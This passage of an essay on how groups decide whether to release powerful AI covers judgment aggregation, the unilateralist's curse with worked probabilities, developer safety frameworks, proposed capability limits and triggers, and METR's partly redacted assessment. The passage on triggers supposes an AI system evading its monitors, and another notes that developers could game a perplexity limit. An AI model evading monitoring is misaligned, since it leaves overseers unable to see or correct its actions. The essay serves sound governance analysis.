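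On one panel, each expert is worried about a different route, so all three refuse. On another, each expert splits her high estimates between two routes, so all three would release. Every event can still get one estimate of 50% and two of 10% on both panels. A rule that treats members alike and pools each event separately then gives both panels the same result, so it must overrule one panel's unanimous choice.

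Nehring also considers a rule that never overrules a unanimous conclusion. The panel chooses the consistent set of answers whose least popular answer has the most support. Suppose that on a panel of seven, five members trust the safeguards, four think the benefits justify the risk, and five oppose release. The panel follows the two majorities of five and finds, against the majority of four, that the benefits don't justify the risk. If two members stopped trusting the safeguards, the panel would reverse its finding about the benefits, although no one had changed their mind about the benefits. Nehring objects that such a finding only rationalises a decision the panel has already made.

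A board deciding for the public, like the trustees, may follow its premises even when all its members disagree with the result. But if every director opposes a release that the premises support, the board should at least find out why before it acts.

### The unilateralist's curse

A vote requires a group that will abide by the result. If several companies can each release a dangerous system, the one that judges release most favourably makes the decision. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the resulting bias towards action the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, which *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes as the risk that the winning bidder has paid too much.

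In their model, each of N agents wants to act only if acting would benefit everyone. Each one's estimate of the value is the true value plus a random error, and each acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of thinking otherwise, then

P(at least one agent acts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value of a release is −1. Each company then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial, and the chance that at least one of five companies does so is 58%. None of them is selfish or biased, and their average estimate is about right. But whether the release happens depends only on the highest of the five estimates, which is too high by 1.16 on average.

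The same assumptions show how other ways of deciding would change the result for five companies.

| Who decides | Chance of a harmful release (value −1) | Chance of a beneficial release (value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one company | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One company chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

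Averaging does best overall because it uses the size of each estimate, but it requires honest estimates on a common scale. A majority vote follows the median estimate and does nearly as well without that requirement. Giving every company a veto reverses the curse, since the outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate, and more than half of the good releases never happen. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The table assumes that a harmful release does as much harm as a good release does good. If the harm could be extinction, a group might reasonably give up many benefits to avoid it.

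Companies that can't communicate can still correct for the curse. Each can ask what the release would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, because its decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, an agent using this method acts only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. A simpler method is to imagine a vote among everyone who could act and go ahead only if a majority would approve.

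Similar reasoning can undermine a rule that requires unanimity. A director's vote decides the matter only if all four of her colleagues have voted for release. Suppose she puts the risk at 2%, above the 1% threshold. If she thinks each colleague's "yes" vote would reflect independent evidence that halves the odds, she should put the risk at 0.13% in the only case where her vote matters, and so vote "yes" herself. If all five directors reason this way, their votes no longer reflect their own evidence, and the veto provides much less protection than it seems to.

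Voting and averaging also work less well when people make the same mistakes. If half of the variance in the companies' errors comes from a shared source, such as a flawed safety test, the chance that their average estimate favours the harmful release rises from 1% to 10%. Even with unlimited members, it would still be 8%. Bostrom and colleagues say that voting reduces bias only if members' biases are at least partly independent. AI developers train similar systems, read the same research and hire from one another, so a majority vote among them is weaker evidence than the model suggests. Shared errors also weaken the curse, because a sixth company that copies the other five adds no new chance of a mistake.

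It is also unclear who should vote. If only those able to build a dangerous system vote, the electorate leans towards optimists, because it leaves out anyone who thought building one was a bad idea and so chose not to develop the ability. It also leaves out the public, who would bear most of the harm. But Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding a country that wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

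The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without permission has often brought progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers though most people with access to them presumably would not have. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. The objection is weaker for releases that nobody can undo. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, expecting little harm, and they became the country's most reviled pest.

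The model doesn't fully describe the AI race, because it assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. Developers who trust themselves more than their rivals reject that assumption. A developer may even think that a release is harmful in itself but better than letting a rival go first. In that case, a vote helps only if it also binds the rival.

### Safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks divide a release decision into questions about capabilities and safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a system with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership makes the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 likewise paired capability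 thresholds with required safeguards. The thresholds are based on what a system can do, so the people applying them don't have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe.

Under such a framework, a system can pass either by being below the threshold or by having good enough safeguards. This changes which kind of vote is more cautious. Suppose one reviewer thinks the system is below the threshold but has poor safeguards, a second thinks it is above the threshold with good safeguards, and a third thinks it is above the threshold with poor ones. The first two would release it, so a company that records only its reviewers' final votes would release it. But most of the reviewers think the system is above the threshold, and most think its safeguards are poor, so voting on the premises leads to refusal.

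### Agreeing on triggers

In late 2026 the leaders of two AI companies proposed industry-wide rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the systems do.

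OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next word is one eighth, its perplexity is 8. Lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at the evaluation group METR who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing but preferred it to computing power alone, because developers are also learning to use computing power more efficiently.

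On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) supports shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on this one. The measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a system capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit based on it would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. A developer could then stay under the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

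People who disagree about a risk can still agree on a trigger, an event that would lead them all to favour the same act. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, a concerned colleague puts it at 25%, and both would stop at 1% or above. Only the colleague would stop now. Suppose also that if a system evaded its monitors, the sceptic would multiply the odds by 20 and reach about 2%, and the colleague would multiply them by three and reach 50%. They can therefore agree in advance to stop if that happens, although their estimates would still differ by a factor of about 25.

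This gives the colleague only part of what she wants, because if the warning sign doesn't appear, development continues at a risk she puts at close to 25%. OpenAI's proposal is stricter in form, since developers would have to stop at each limit until they had shown that their safeguards were sufficient. But where to put the limits is as contentious as the probabilities were. According to Constantin, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, but it fairly describes what the proposal would currently prevent.

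The curse could also return if each developer judges for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient. The developer with the most favourable view of its own safeguards will then pass the limit first and put pressure on the rest. OpenAI acknowledges this pressure, saying that it put itself at a real competitive disadvantage when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. An outside body that judged every developer by the same test would remove this problem, although any error in the test would affect all its decisions.

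Some triggers require almost no judgment. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes a commitment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. People can check a date without estimating any risk, though they have to agree on which models advance the frontier. The drawback is that the delay is the same whether the model is safe or dangerous.

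Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things that are closer to the danger: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Any of these could serve as a trigger. Using several would make a limit harder to game, but Nehring's theorem covers rules such as "stop if any two of four measures cross their limits." If reviewers disagree about the readings, combining their answers on each measure could produce a decision that contradicts what every reviewer's own answers imply.

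### Verdicts and recorded reasons

Verdicts have a practical advantage when the reasons are secret, because they can still be published. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Without METR's published conclusions, outsiders would have learned very little.

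But they can't combine that verdict with what they know themselves. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a second evaluator reached the same conclusion, readers couldn't tell whether it had found new evidence or read the same documents in the same way. That difference can matter a lot, as the example of the three directors at 0.8% shows. METR did secure the right to disclose whether its findings relied on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are.

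A vote also has a legitimacy that a formula lacks, because people who lose a fair vote have had the same say as everyone else and nobody has decided how much their utilities count. Nehring describes a rival view, common among supporters of deliberative democracy, that a decision gains legitimacy from reasons the group has endorsed together. On that view, good reasons may justify an outcome that only a minority favours. This matters for AI because the director at 25% may be the one who has understood a test result correctly, and in a vote she can prevail only by persuading a colleague.

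A group can record its members' reasons without deciding by them. The three directors could each write down a probability, a view on each premise and the highest risk they would accept, and then vote. They would see from the record that the linear pool was more than eight times their threshold. Before releasing the system, they could then ask what the third director knew. The record would also let them reopen the decision if a later test contradicted one of their premises. Members may distort a written probability if they expect it to be used against them, but they have less reason to do so when the vote alone decides.
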